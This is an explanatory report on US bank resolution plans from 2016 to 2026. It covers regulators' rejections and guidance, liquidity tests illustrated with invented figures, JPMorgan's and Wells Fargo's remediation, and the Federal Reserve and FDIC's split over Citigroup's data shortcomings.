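The agencies also made allowances for events outside a bank's control. Goldman Sachs assumed that a bankruptcy court would issue the order the bank needed to stop other firms from terminating their derivatives contracts. The agencies found this assumption poorly supported, but they did not ask the bank to predict the ruling. They told it to work out in full the legal arrangement it would put to the court, and suggested drafting the emergency motion and its best arguments in advance.

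Some outside critics were less worried about missing detail than about whether the plans' assumptions were true. Americans for Financial Reform (2016), a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wrote to the agencies in March 2016 to ask whether banks would be able to obtain enough funding during bankruptcy and whether they had simplified their structures enough to separate the parts. It argued that the agencies should find the plans not credible if the banks had not addressed these issues. Demanding more detail would not be enough, because a bank could forecast every day's borrowing in bankruptcy without having found anyone willing to lend.

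The industry emphasized the banks' greater strength. On the day of the announcement, the Financial Services Forum (2016) stated that capital had doubled and liquidity tripled over the previous six years. Those gains made failure less likely and gave banks more resources in a resolution. But the agencies were assessing what would happen if a bank still failed, and a large reserve would not help much if the bank's directors acted too late or could not access the money.

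### What the redactions hide

*Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans* (Grosshandler, Krimminger and O'Neal, 2016) described the redactions in the newly published letters as limited. Outsiders can follow most of the agencies' reasoning and see what each bank had to fix, but much of the evidence is missing.

Many of the redacted details are amounts and names. In JPMorgan's letter, the agencies blacked out how much support the parent planned to provide and which foreign branch held the cash that might be trapped. In Goldman Sachs's letter, they removed the length of the runway and the volume of derivatives that the bank had not dealt with. They also withheld how many regional units Wells Fargo planned to split its main bank into. They had good reason to hide some of this, since naming a branch that might face heavy withdrawals could help cause them. According to American Banker, they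 blacked out much of their criticism of Bank of New York Mellon's liquidity plan. Liquidity was not among that bank's deficiencies, so the hidden criticism must have concerned a shortcoming or a less serious point.

Other redactions make it harder to learn what the agencies considered too vague. The agencies quoted some of Wells Fargo's rules as examples that were not specific enough, then blacked out the quotations. They did the same with a passage from JPMorgan's plan that made them doubt whether directors would receive information in time. Readers therefore cannot judge the wording for themselves or compare it with wording that the agencies accepted from another bank.

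## How did the letters and guidance make the plans specific?

When the agencies rejected a living will in April 2016, they told the bank what its next submission had to contain and when it was due. They also gave the eight largest US banks a common set of expectations for 2017. In both cases, they specified what a bank had to measure and decide but mostly let the bank choose the numbers.

### What a remedy looked like

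In their letter to JPMorgan, the Federal Reserve and FDIC described each deficiency, listed what the bank had to submit to fix it, and set the same deadline for all of them, October 1, 2016. To fix its triggers, for example, JPMorgan had to amend the directors' playbooks, or submit a project plan for amending them, so that they contained "clearly identified triggers linked to specific actions". Some triggers had to send information up to senior managers and directors as the bank's condition worsened, and others had to lead to a timely bankruptcy filing. At a minimum, all of them had to use measures of capital, liquidity and market conditions.

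To fix its cash estimates, JPMorgan had to build a better model, compare its results with the old model's, and explain how it had changed its funding in response. It could not easily have met the last requirement by adding pages to its plan, because it would have had little to explain if it had not moved any money.

JPMorgan had to write "clear and actionable" rules for its legal structure and set up procedures for applying them continuously. It also had to analyze how it would get new capital to its British trading company in a range of failures. For each business it might sell, it had to list potential buyers, analyze the obstacles and write a detailed project plan.

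JPMorgan's October submission counted as its plan for 2016, but it had to cover only the deficiencies and include a status report on the shortcomings. The bank also had to write a public section explaining what it had done.

The agencies did not prescribe a dollar amount of cash, a trigger level or a number of businesses to prepare for sale. A bank could therefore give a specific but wrong answer, so the agencies would have to judge the new plan's content as well as its completeness.

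### One set of expectations for eight banks

The FDIC and Federal Reserve's *Guidance for 2017 §165(d) Annual Resolution Plan Submissions* came out at the same time as the letters. It applied to all eight banks, including Citigroup, whose plan neither agency had rejected. Its wording on liquidity and triggers is nearly identical to that in JPMorgan's letter, so every bank could see roughly what the agencies had demanded of a bank whose plan they had rejected.

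In 2013 the agencies had mostly asked for descriptions, but now they often asked for capabilities that an examiner could test. For example, a bank should be able to identify by the next day which securities each of its companies had pledged to a particular clearing house. A subsidiary that provided computer systems or other services to the rest of the group should have enough working capital to cover its contract costs for six months, or for as long as the group would need to stabilize. The bank should keep its service agreements in a searchable repository and change any terms that would end them automatically if the parent failed.

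The agencies set two tests for capital and two for liquidity. In each pair, one test covers where the bank keeps its resources in normal times, and the other covers how much its subsidiaries would need after the parent goes bankrupt. For capital, a regulated subsidiary should stay at or above the "well-capitalized" level throughout. A subsidiary with no capital requirement should have about as much capital as it would need for an investment-grade credit rating.

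### Where the cash has to be

The first liquidity test has the cumbersome name "resolution liquidity adequacy and positioning", or RLAP. A bank carries it out as follows:

1. For each material entity, count the high-quality liquid assets, meaning cash and securities that the entity can sell quickly at little loss.
2. Subtract the net cash that would leave the entity over at least 30 days of stress, including payments to other companies in the group.
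3. Add up the shortfalls of all the entities that come out negative, and ignore the surpluses of the others.
4. Make sure the parent holds at least that total in liquid assets.

The figures below are invented, in billions of dollars, and leave out the parent's own cash.

| Subsidiary | Liquid assets | Net outflows | Stand-alone position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | +40 |
| B | 30 | 50 | -20 |
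| C | 25 | 40 | -15 |
| Total | 125 | 120 | +5 |

The three subsidiaries together have a surplus of 5, so a bank that pooled their cash might conclude that it needed no more. Under RLAP the parent must hold 35, enough to cover B and C without using A's surplus. In general, the parent needs at least the sum of max(0, -*n*) over all material entities, where *n* is an entity's stand-alone position.

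A's surplus doesn't count because A might be unable to share it. If A is abroad, its regulator may ring-fence the cash. The same caution applies to loans within the group. If B has borrowed overnight from A, B must assume that A will not renew the loan, just as it would with an outside lender.

The parent can place some of the 35 in its subsidiaries in advance. If it gives 20 to B, B breaks even and the parent needs to keep only 15 for C. Cash already in a subsidiary is sure to be there when trouble starts, but the parent may not be able to move it to another subsidiary that needs it more. Cash at the parent can go wherever the losses occur, provided it arrives in time. The FDIC and Federal Reserve told banks to balance the two rather than rely entirely on either.

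They also let the parent count money it had deposited at the US branch of the group's main bank. They did not extend this to deposits at a foreign branch, where JPMorgan had left some of the money its 2015 plan relied on.

The result depends heavily on the outflows in the second step. The agencies let each bank take these from its own internal stress tests, so a bank could follow the method and still assume the wrong outflows. If B assumed it would lose 35 instead of 50, its shortfall would be only 5 and the parent could hold 20 instead of 35.

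### When the parent has to file

The second test, "resolution liquidity execution need" (RLEN), estimates how much cash the surviving subsidiaries would need after the parent files for bankruptcy. Directors use the estimate to decide when to file, because the parent must file before the group's liquid assets fall below it.

Each material entity's liquidity need has two parts. One is the minimum it requires to operate, which covers payments during the day, operating expenses and working capital. The other is its peak funding need, the largest cumulative amount of cash it would lose before it stabilized. JPMorgan Chase's *Resolution Plan Public Filing* (2016) describes adding the two together.

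Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a subsidiary needs $4 billion to operate. After its parent files for bankruptcy, it loses $3 billion in cash on the first day, $5 billion on the second and $3 billion on the third, then gets $2 billion back on the fourth. It is down $9 billion after four days, but it was down $11 billion after three, so it needs $15 billion in total. A bank that forecast only the first two days would estimate $12 billion and leave the subsidiary short of cash on the third. This is why the agencies objected to the missing days in JPMorgan's forecasts.

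Now suppose that the subsidiaries need $60 billion in total, the group's liquid assets are falling by $10 billion a day, and the bankruptcy filing takes three days to prepare. The bank must start preparing while it still has at least $60 billion + (3 × $10 billion) = $90 billion. If it waits until it has $70 billion, it will have only $40 billion when it files, which is $20 billion too little.

Even a trigger of $90 billion leaves no margin for error. If withdrawals speed up to $15 billion a day, the bank will have $45 billion left when it files. Longer preparation would also raise the trigger. JPMorgan Chase's *2017 Resolution Plan Public Filing* (2017) assumes 13 days of preparation in its financial model, and with the invented figures above, that would require a trigger of $190 billion.

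### Triggers and playbooks

The FDIC and Federal Reserve wanted triggers for three kinds of action: passing information to senior managers and directors, supplying subsidiaries with capital and cash, and filing for bankruptcy. Each bank had to define the points at which it would move from normal business into a period of stress, and then into its final preparations for failure. It had to set each trigger early enough to finish the necessary preparation, including drafting court papers and holding board meetings.

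The playbooks had to name everyone responsible and give the time allowed for each action. A vague plan might say that management will consider appropriate steps if liquidity deteriorates. An invented trigger that came closer to the agencies' demands would be:

> When the group's liquid assets fall below $90 billion, the treasurer tells the board within two hours. The board meets within twelve hours to decide whether to prepare for bankruptcy. If the board decides to prepare, the general counsel completes the court papers within three days.

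An examiner could check whether the treasurer can measure liquid assets quickly enough and whether three days is realistic. After a crisis, anyone with the records could tell whether the bank had followed the rule.

The agencies also asked for the playbooks to cover directors' legal duties and conflicts of interest. The directors of a failing parent have to give much of its remaining money to its subsidiaries to save them. The parent's creditors may then argue in court that the directors wronged them or that the transfers were unlawful. A director may also sit on the boards of both the parent and a subsidiary, whose interests differ at that point.

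Each bank therefore had to analyze the likely legal challenges and choose its best defenses. The agencies suggested that banks consider a binding contract to support the subsidiaries, with clear triggers, collateral and agreed damages for a breach. They also suggested placing money in the subsidiaries in advance, or creating a holding company between the parent and its subsidiaries.

A trigger in a contract can bind a bank more tightly than one in a playbook. In JPMorgan's revised plan, the playbook's last trigger before bankruptcy requires the directors to meet and vote, but they can vote against filing. The bank's support contract, however, obliges the parent to hand over most of its remaining assets once it reaches that point.

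### Parts to sell and derivatives to wind down

The sale options needed similar detail. For each business it might sell, a bank should prepare a valuation, an assessment of legal risks and separate financial statements. It should also set up a "data room", a collection of documents that a buyer can inspect, and update it every year. To fill a data room, a bank would have to do in advance much of the work that JPMorgan had put off.

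The expectations on derivatives applied only to the five banks with large trading businesses: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley. They had to analyze two ways of winding down their derivatives portfolios. In a "passive" wind-down, the trading companies fail to regain investment-grade ratings and cannot make new private trades with other dealers. They let their existing contracts expire, and can protect themselves against market movements only with products that trade on an exchange or go through a clearing house. In an "active" wind-down, the bank also ends contracts early or packages them for sale to other dealers. Each bank had to estimate the losses and cash needs in both cases and add them to its estimates of what its subsidiaries would need.

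The agencies' letter to JPMorgan has tables attached for the active wind-down. For each material entity, the bank enters the total face value of its derivatives at the start, how much would mature, how much it would terminate or transfer to other dealers, and how much would remain. If the bank does not know how to dispose of part of the portfolio, it must leave that part in the final balance or enter it under "other actions" and specify them. Further tables show what the group's companies owe each other.

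The agencies also set common definitions and dates. For the 2017 plans, every bank had to start from its positions on December 31, 2016. Reviewers could therefore compare the five banks' estimates directly, which would have been very difficult if each had chosen its own format.

### What JPMorgan changed

JPMorgan filed its revision on the October deadline and a full plan in June 2017. Its public summaries, the source for the two right-hand columns below, describe changes to both the plan and the bank.

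| Subject | 2015 plan | October 2016 | 2017 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for simplifying the structure | Many principles that required no action | Rewritten rules in nine categories, with measures for applying them | Rules applied to all entities |
| Triggers | Actions not tied to triggers | Thresholds for the whole group; expanded playbooks for the six most important entities | Playbooks for every material entity; separate triggers for supporting subsidiaries |
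| Cash | Plan to move money around the group as bankruptcy approached | Cash placed in each material entity, plus a central reserve | Both liquidity estimates automated |
| Support for subsidiaries | Contract still in development | New holding company; secured support contract signed | First transfers complete; contract amended |
| Ownership | British trading company several layers below the main US bank | Decision to remove several layers; merger of two US broker-dealers | Simpler ownership and funding of the British company |
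| Sale options | A limited, generic set | 16 businesses with playbooks and data rooms | 22 businesses |
| Derivatives | No adequate fallback if other firms stopped trading with it | Active wind-down over 18 months | Separate analysis of a passive wind-down |

JPMorgan's new rules for its legal structure took effect on September 30, 2016. The bank grouped them into categories such as "clean lines of ownership" and explained how each rule would help in a failure. One measure compares the number of companies a business has with the minimum it needs. Managers must apply the rules whenever they create a company, and a dedicated group reviews the whole structure each year. If a company does not meet a rule, managers must escalate the case. This limits, but does not remove, the discretion the agencies had complained about.

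The triggers now combine several measures, and the directors must act if any one threshold is breached. If the bank's cash falls too low, for example, they must act even if its capital is still sound. Sharp movements in the bank's share price, or in the cost of insuring its debt against default, must be reported to senior risk officers. By 2017 JPMorgan had also divided the path from normal business to the aftermath of bankruptcy into six stages, and had moved the trigger for its recovery plan, which is meant to prevent failure, to an earlier point.

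The biggest structural change was a new intermediate company, JPMorgan Chase Holdings LLC. The parent gave the new company most of its assets, including nearly all its direct subsidiaries except the main bank. The new company has no outside creditors and holds a cash reserve for any subsidiary that runs short. Under the support contract, it must supply that cash if the parent is about to fail. Collateral backs the obligation, and the damages for a breach would be at least as large as the obligation, so the company would gain nothing by refusing to pay.

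This arrangement addresses both the timing problem and the legal problem. JPMorgan moved the assets while it was clearly solvent, which makes it harder for creditors to argue later that a failing parent company gave its money away. The bank concluded that such challenges "should be without merit", but this is its own legal opinion, and no court has ruled on it.

JPMorgan also changed its everyday funding. It replaced some overnight loans between its companies with longer ones and cut the derivatives trades between its British trading company and the main bank's London branch by more than half. It moved some of the parent's deposits from the London branch to New York, where they would count toward the positioning test.

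Some of the improvements look less impressive on closer reading. JPMorgan Chase described the study that identified its 16 sale options as an objective analysis by experts. The experts were the bank's own investment bankers, who knew the market but were not independent. The number of material entities also did not fall between the two filings. The bank expected to have 30 at the end of 2016, including the new holding company, and reported 30 in 2017. That number is a poor measure of how simple the ownership between them is, and the bank had already merged two broker-dealers by the first filing. But the number of entities is one of the few measures of complexity that the public can follow.

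### How much an outsider can check

An outsider can check the names and locations of the material entities, and can confirm that the new holding company exists and that the broker-dealers merged. A bank would find it very difficult to invent these facts in a public filing. An outsider can also see that the plan now has a trigger for each stage.

JPMorgan did not publish the most important numbers. It named its nine categories of structural rules but did not give the rules themselves, and it drew a diagram of its triggers without the thresholds. In its 2016 filing, it reported that its British trading company held more than 100% of the cash and capital it was projected to need, but gave neither amount. Its filing for 2017 puts the whole group's high-quality liquid assets at $524 billion, but the positioning test depends on how much each subsidiary has, so the total cannot show that the group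 would pass.

JPMorgan's 2017 filing also contains a table rating the bank's own progress on 18 items from the agencies' guidance. The bank rated all 18 as fully addressed and claimed to have gone further than the agencies asked on 16 of them. The public cannot test most of those ratings, but the agencies could because they had the full plan. They had already accepted the October 2016 fixes.

JPMorgan has a good reason to keep the thresholds secret, since lenders who knew them might rush to withdraw their money just before the bank reached one. It has less reason to keep the structural rules secret, because disclosing how many layers of ownership a subsidiary may have is unlikely to start a run.

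JPMorgan's public response suggests some of the names that the Federal Reserve and FDIC blacked out in their letter. The agencies had demanded that the bank analyze the financial links between two branches and another company. In its response, JPMorgan reported analyzing the links between its London branch, its New York branch and its British trading company, and moving the parent's deposits out of London. The foreign branch where the parent's cash might get stuck was therefore probably London. This helps explain what the bank fixed, but not how much money was at risk.

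### Did the guidance work like a binding rule?

A US agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule can bind anyone. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal rulemaking, makes an exception for statements of policy, which explain how an agency intends to use its powers. The agencies issued the guidance for the 2017 plans without first asking for comments. Critics object that this approach lets regulators create binding obligations while avoiding the process meant to restrain them.

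The text of the guidance partly supports that objection. The FDIC and Federal Reserve warned that they might find a plan not credible if it did not satisfactorily address the listed issues. A bank that had just seen five other banks' plans fail would be unlikely to treat the list as optional. JPMorgan repeatedly called the items "requirements" in its public filings and reported its progress on each one.

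The agencies can reply that the legal test never changed and that departing from the guidance did not in itself violate the law. In a September 2018 joint statement, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and other financial regulators said that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law and that they do not take enforcement action based on it.

The wording partly supports them. The guidance mostly tells banks what they "should" do, while the letter to JPMorgan often uses "must". Likewise, under the instructions for the derivatives tables, a bank with a joint deficiency in its trading plans had to include the tables, while other banks "should" include them in 2017. The agencies also allowed a bank to propose a later date for work that depended on others, such as a step that needed another regulator's approval, and promised to consider each case separately.

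This answer is stronger as a legal point than as a description of how banks behave. A bank that ignored the guidance would have had to persuade both agencies that its own approach was as good, and it risked limits on its business if it failed. Few boards would take that risk to avoid building a cash model. Still, the banks had complained that the standard was too vague, and any clarification would have influenced what they did. The stronger complaint is that the agencies skipped a public comment period, since they could have been just as specific after holding one. However, that would have taken time, and the banks needed clear instructions well before July 2017.

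Detailed expectations may also encourage box-ticking, where a bank concentrates on satisfying each item and stops thinking about what could go wrong. JPMorgan's table of 18 items looks very much like a checklist. Eight banks working from the same list may all prepare for the same imagined crisis and share the same blind spots.

The agencies tried to guard against this by warning that the list was incomplete and that each bank should also look for obstacles arising from its own structure and strategy. The warning probably helped less than the choice of items, because a bank has to make real changes to place cash in a subsidiary or sign a secured contract. JPMorgan adopted two of the defenses the agencies had suggested, the holding company and the binding contract. Even if it did so mainly to please the agencies, its subsidiaries gained a legal claim to support.

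Box-ticking is a greater danger for the analytical items. A bank could fill in every cell of the derivatives tables with optimistic estimates. JPMorgan calculated in 2016 that it could unwind 95% of its investment bank's derivatives in 18 months, and concluded that the remainder would not threaten the financial system. The bank had to commit to a figure in the tables, but someone still had to judge whether other dealers would buy those contracts in a crisis.

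### The changes of 2019

The agencies changed their process for the next version of the guidance, publishing a proposal in 2018 and inviting comments before they issued the final text in the Federal Register in February 2019. It covered the same eight banks and kept the main tests for capital and liquidity. Most of the revisions concerned payment services and derivatives. The comment period let banks and their critics argue about the expectations before the agencies applied them to a plan. The text was still guidance, so it was no more legally binding than before.

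Later in 2019 the agencies also amended the rule itself, again after public comment. The amended rule put the definitions of "deficiency" and "shortcoming" into the regulations and introduced the current two-year cycle for the largest banks. The targeted plan in that cycle covers capital, liquidity, how the bank would recapitalize its subsidiaries, important changes since the last plan, and any subject on which the agencies have asked for more information.

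The longer cycle gives banks more time to act on comments, but a weakness can also last longer before the next plan is due, unless the agencies call it a deficiency. The detailed tests, including RLAP and RLEN, stayed in the guidance, so the agencies can revise them without amending the rule. However, a bank can still argue that it has met the legal standard another way.

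## What happened to banks whose plans still fell short?

In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and FDIC jointly rejected the plans of five banks. Four of them, Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase and State Street, fixed their deficiencies by the October deadline, according to the regulators' *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016), published on December 13. The agencies found that Wells Fargo had fixed only one of its three deficiencies, and restricted its growth until it fixed the other two. Wells Fargo was the first major US bank to be sanctioned over its living will, according to American Banker's *Four takeaways after Wells failed its living will test*. None of the eight largest has been sanctioned since, because the agencies have not jointly found a deficiency in any of their later plans.

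### Why Wells Fargo failed a second time

Wells Fargo looked easier to wind down than most of its rivals. Its *2016 Resolution Plan Submission* (2016) lists only five material entities, including the parent. The main bank and its subsidiaries held about 90% of the group's assets, and foreign loans made up about 3%. The group had closed more than 1,200 companies since it took over Wachovia, another large bank, at the end of 2008.

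Wells Fargo's strategy was more complicated than its structure. Most of the largest banks had by then chosen a "single point of entry", in which only the parent goes bankrupt. *The Long Journey to “Adequate”* (Fauver, 2017) describes Wells Fargo as the only one of the eight with a "multiple point of entry" strategy, in which different authorities take over different parts of the group. The parent would go through bankruptcy, while the FDIC would take over the main bank, move most of its business into a bridge bank, and then sell parts of the bridge bank region by region.

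Wells Fargo kept most of its technology and support staff inside the main bank. It presented this as an advantage because the main bank would not depend much on its sister companies. But the arrangement probably made it harder to sell the branches by region, since a buyer of the Texas branches, for example, would need systems that the branches in every other state also used.

Wells Fargo told the agencies in October that it had fixed all three deficiencies. It had put more people on resolution planning, rewritten its rules for simplifying its structure and changed its policy on creating and closing subsidiaries. The agencies accepted its fix for the governance deficiency, which arose from the errors in its 2015 plan. The bank now had ways to verify independently that its departments had coordinated and reviewed their work, and its managers were actively overseeing the process.

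The agencies did not accept Wells Fargo's answer on structure. When the bank applied its new rules to its existing companies, it called for "additional research and further assessments", as Fauver quotes the agencies' December letter. Its old rules had been too vague to apply, and it was now promising to work out later how the new ones applied. The agencies also objected that its plans to simplify "do not address the specific resolvability risks related to the firm's bridge bank strategy", according to American Banker's *Why Wells Failed Its Second Living Will Test*. General rules about simple ownership could suit almost any bank, but Wells Fargo also needed to show that its structure would let the FDIC split the main bank into regional units. It had not given enough detail to show that this was feasible.

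Wells Fargo's second remaining deficiency, on shared services, was mostly unfinished work. The bank had not shown how its parts would function if the parent no longer existed to support them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Feds slap restrictions on Wells Fargo after finding bank unprepared* (2016). To fix this, Wells Fargo had to identify the services each part used and connect them to its plans for the group's structure.

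State Street had deficiencies on the same two subjects as Wells Fargo and the same six months to fix them, and it passed, so the deadline alone does not explain Wells Fargo's failure. However, Wells Fargo may have had more to do, because State Street did not have to show that it could split its main bank into regional pieces.

### The restrictions on Wells Fargo

The agencies set out the penalties in stages, so the bank knew what would follow if it failed again:

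1. From December 13, 2016, Wells Fargo could not establish new international bank entities or acquire any non-bank subsidiary.
2. It had to file another revision by March 31, 2017. If both agencies found that one inadequate, they would cap the group's non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their level on September 30, 2016.
3. If the deficiencies remained after two years, the agencies could order the bank to sell assets or operations.

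The first stage of restrictions matched the fault in the plan. Wells Fargo did not yet have workable rules for deciding where a subsidiary belonged, so the agencies barred it from buying more non-bank subsidiaries until it had them, but did not restrict its existing business.

The direct cost to Wells Fargo was probably small. The company had $1.9 trillion in assets, mostly in the United States, and had made a profit of $5.6 billion in the previous quarter. It had been selling non-bank businesses, including its crop insurance and warranty operations, so a ban on buying new ones was unlikely to disrupt its plans much. Even the threatened cap would have left the main bank free to grow. Investors did not seem alarmed. The Los Angeles Times reported that the shares fell by less than 1% in evening trading after the announcement, though a few hours of trading is too short a period to show the full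 cost.

Wells Fargo was also in the middle of a scandal. Its employees had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission, and in September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle with regulators. Its chief executive retired the next month. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at the investment firm Cowen, thought the scandal made regulators more likely to take a hard line, although it had no direct connection with the living will.

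That may have affected how severe the agencies were, but it can't explain the deficiencies, because the agencies had identified all three in April, months before the settlement. They also accepted the bank's work on governance, where a regulator angry about the scandal could most easily have failed the bank again.

### How the bank recovered

Wells Fargo filed its revision in March 2017. On April 24, the Federal Reserve and FDIC boards voted unanimously to accept it and lift the restrictions (*Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies*, 2017). The restrictions had lasted 132 days, and the agencies never imposed the asset cap.

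The bank had now included its list of critical services in its rules for the group's structure and in the work to apply them, so managers deciding where a subsidiary belonged would also have to consider who depended on it. The agencies called the rules "clear" and "actionable", and judged that the rules would make the firm easier to resolve "given the firm's bridge bank strategy". In December, the agencies had complained that the bank's work was not specific to that strategy.

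The agencies had passed Wells Fargo without making it adopt the other large banks' strategy, a single point of entry. PwC (2017) compared the plans filed that July and found that seven of the eight largest banks used that strategy, while Wells Fargo still planned for a bridge bank. These events do not support the strongest version of what many observers had concluded from the December rejection, that the regulators simply preferred a single point of entry.

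The agencies may still have pushed Wells Fargo toward the usual approach. In early 2017 the bank told investors that its parent would sign a support agreement with a new intermediate holding company and transfer many of its own assets to it. Fauver notes that this arrangement resembles that approach, although the bank said its preferred strategy had not changed. She could not determine whether the agreement had helped persuade the agencies. The Federal Reserve declined to clarify the bank's strategy, and the FDIC did not respond to requests for comment.

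The agencies also worked much faster than they had in the early years. They judged the five October submissions in less than eleven weeks and Wells Fargo's March revision in less than eight. They had far less to read, because each bank had to address only its deficiencies, and the agencies had already written down what would fix them.

### The rounds from 2017 to 2026

A pass in December 2016 or April 2017 applied only to the bank's 2015 plan. All eight banks had to file full plans in July 2017, and the agencies have announced five sets of results since then. The table counts banks with shortcomings rather than individual shortcomings, because one bank can have several.

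| Results announced | Plans filed | Joint deficiencies | Banks with new shortcomings | Subject of the shortcomings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 2017 | 0 | 4: Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo | No common subject announced |
| December 2019 | 2019 | 0 | 6: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, State Street, Wells Fargo | Producing reliable data under stress |
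| November 2022 | 2021 | 0 | 1: Citigroup | Data quality and management |
| June 2024 | 2023 | 0 (the FDIC alone found one at Citigroup) | 4: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase | Derivatives |
| May 2026 | 2025 | 0 | 0 | None |

The agencies found no deficiencies in 2017 and have found none since, but the number of shortcomings has risen and fallen, and their subjects have changed. In 2016 the agencies often criticized banks for not deciding what they would do or not finishing the preparations. By 2019 they were mostly asking whether a bank's systems could produce the numbers its plan relied on.

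In 2017 the Federal Reserve and FDIC still wanted more work from every bank, including those with no shortcomings. *Agencies announce joint determinations for living wills* (2017) lists four areas: cash within the group, loss-absorbing resources inside subsidiaries, derivatives, and access to payment, clearing and settlement services. The agencies credited the banks with changing their corporate structures so that investors could bear losses in an orderly way.

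The shortcomings found in six banks' plans in 2019 concerned data. Even a good formula for deciding when a bank's parent should file for bankruptcy would be useless if nobody could find out during a crisis how much cash each subsidiary had. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies find no deficiencies in resolution plans from the largest banks* (2019) gave the six banks until March 31, 2020, to submit plans for fixing the shortcomings. The agencies also warned that their next reviews would focus on testing what the banks could do.

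Banks usually fixed a shortcoming by the next round. The agencies closed all of the 2017 shortcomings in 2019, and all six of the 2019 ones after reading the 2021 plans. Citigroup, the exception, fixed its 2019 shortcoming but received a new one about data in 2022 that was still open in May 2026.

### Why the agencies split over Citigroup

The 2022 finding concerned weaknesses in data quality and management that the Federal Reserve had already identified in an October 2020 enforcement action, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2022). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had issued its own order against Citigroup's main bank that same month. Michael Hsu, the acting comptroller and a member of the FDIC's board, called the finding consistent with that order (Hsu, 2022).

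The agencies then tested whether Citigroup could produce accurate figures quickly if a crisis did not follow its 2023 plan (Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2024). They gave the bank different assumptions from those in the plan and asked it to simulate winding down its derivatives and trading positions again, first in a short time and then with enough time for its usual checks.

Citigroup produced "materially inaccurate" estimates of the cash its subsidiaries would need after the parent's bankruptcy (RLEN) and the corresponding amount of capital ("resolution capital execution need," or RCEN). This happened because its systems could not take in new stress scenarios and assumptions, its data were still unreliable, and the checks meant to compensate for those weaknesses did not work well enough.

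An error of this kind could make a precise trigger go off too late. Take the invented bank from earlier, which needs $60 billion when it files and loses $30 billion while it prepares. If its systems wrongly put the need at $45 billion, it will start preparing at $75 billion instead of $90 billion and file with $15 billion too little, even if its directors follow their playbook exactly.

Citigroup's problem was a wrong figure rather than a vague one. The agencies would have had great difficulty finding the error by reading the plan, because it only appeared when they changed the assumptions.

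The FDIC and the Federal Reserve agreed on the facts about Citigroup's plan but disagreed about how serious its weaknesses were. The FDIC called the weaknesses a deficiency "due to their magnitude and impact" and found that the plan failed the statutory test. The Federal Reserve called them a shortcoming and gave no reason in the letter for choosing the milder label. *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2024) explains that when the agencies split between the two labels, their rule treats the problem as a shortcoming. Citigroup therefore faced no penalty and did not have to file a revised plan early.

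The FDIC's board was divided. Travis Hill, its vice chairman, voted against the deficiency and would have supported the lesser finding of a shortcoming. He wrote in *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill* (2024) that the problems with data and controls were longstanding and that supervisors were already addressing them through several enforcement actions. He added that Citigroup was partway through a multiyear effort to fix them, which its managers had made a priority.

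Hill's argument is a reasonable case against punishing the bank again, since a limit on its growth might not have helped it repair its data systems any sooner. It is a weaker defense of the plan, because the statutory test concerns what would happen if the bank failed, and the bank could fail before the repair is finished. The agencies could also have found a deficiency without imposing a penalty. Citigroup would still have had to revise its plan by a set date, and the agencies were already worried about how long the data problems would take to fix.

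By September 1, 2024, Citigroup had to list the main actions it would take and when it would complete them, and it had to show in its 2025 plan that it had finished them. It also needed independent confirmation that the new controls worked and that the results were reliable. The agencies suggested that the bank regularly report its progress to its directors and the agencies, and flag any missed or extended deadlines.

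### The clean round of May 2026

On May 22, 2026, the Federal Reserve and FDIC announced in *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) that they had found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 plans of the eight largest US banks or in the plans of 56 foreign banks. They also judged that Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan had satisfactorily addressed the derivatives weaknesses in their 2023 plans.

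Citigroup had built a new forecasting system that could produce daily reports for each material entity and model several scenarios. It had also set up central sources for its data. The agencies tested whether Citigroup could respond if its subsidiaries needed more money than the intermediate holding company had, and they were satisfied with the result. The bank could, for example, sell assets faster, delay less important payments or borrow from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for lending to banks.

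The agencies' announcement of "no shortcomings" in the 2025 plans meant no new ones, and it left out one large exception. In their letter to Citigroup, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2026) wrote that the data shortcoming from the bank's 2021 plan was still outstanding. They did not expect the bank to resolve it until it had dealt with the weaknesses behind the Federal Reserve's 2020 order.

### What made banks act on the findings?

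A bank can be penalized only if both agencies reject its plan, and this rule has protected banks three times. Only the FDIC rejected plans in 2014 and Citigroup's plan in 2024, while in April 2016 each agency rejected one bank's plan that the other did not.

Requiring two regulators to agree reduces the risk that one will punish a bank by mistake or out of hostility. A joint finding is also harder to dismiss. Wells Fargo could not point to a sympathetic regulator in December 2016, because both regulators' boards had voted unanimously against it.

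The drawback is that a serious warning may have no formal consequence. In Citigroup's case, the agencies disagreed on the label but wrote a joint letter with one set of instructions, so the disagreement did not affect what the bank had to fix. The disagreement did give the bank until July 2025 to show the results, and it removed the immediate threat of a penalty.

Publishing the letters puts pressure on banks even without a joint finding, because investors, politicians and rival banks can see who has fallen behind. Seiberg noted that Wells Fargo was known as one of the less complex large banks, yet all the others had won approval. If a bank could see only its own result, it could more easily claim that the standard was impossible to meet.

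Share prices are poor evidence of how much this matters. *Citigroup shares slide on resolution plan shortcomings* (Boughedda, 2022) reported that the bank's shares were down more than 2% on the day regulators announced its shortcoming. Wells Fargo's shares fell less after a penalty, but other news could explain part of either fall. Publication also didn't get Citigroup to fix its data quickly, perhaps because the work was very difficult and the bank was already under public orders to do it.

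The strongest evidence that the threat of a penalty improved banks' plans comes from 2016. Banks had filed weak plans for years when they had little to fear. After the joint rejections, four of them fixed their deficiencies in less than six months, and Wells Fargo fixed its last two within four months of the restrictions. But the agencies had sent much clearer instructions along with the threat, so the banks may have improved because they feared a penalty, because they now knew what to do, or both.

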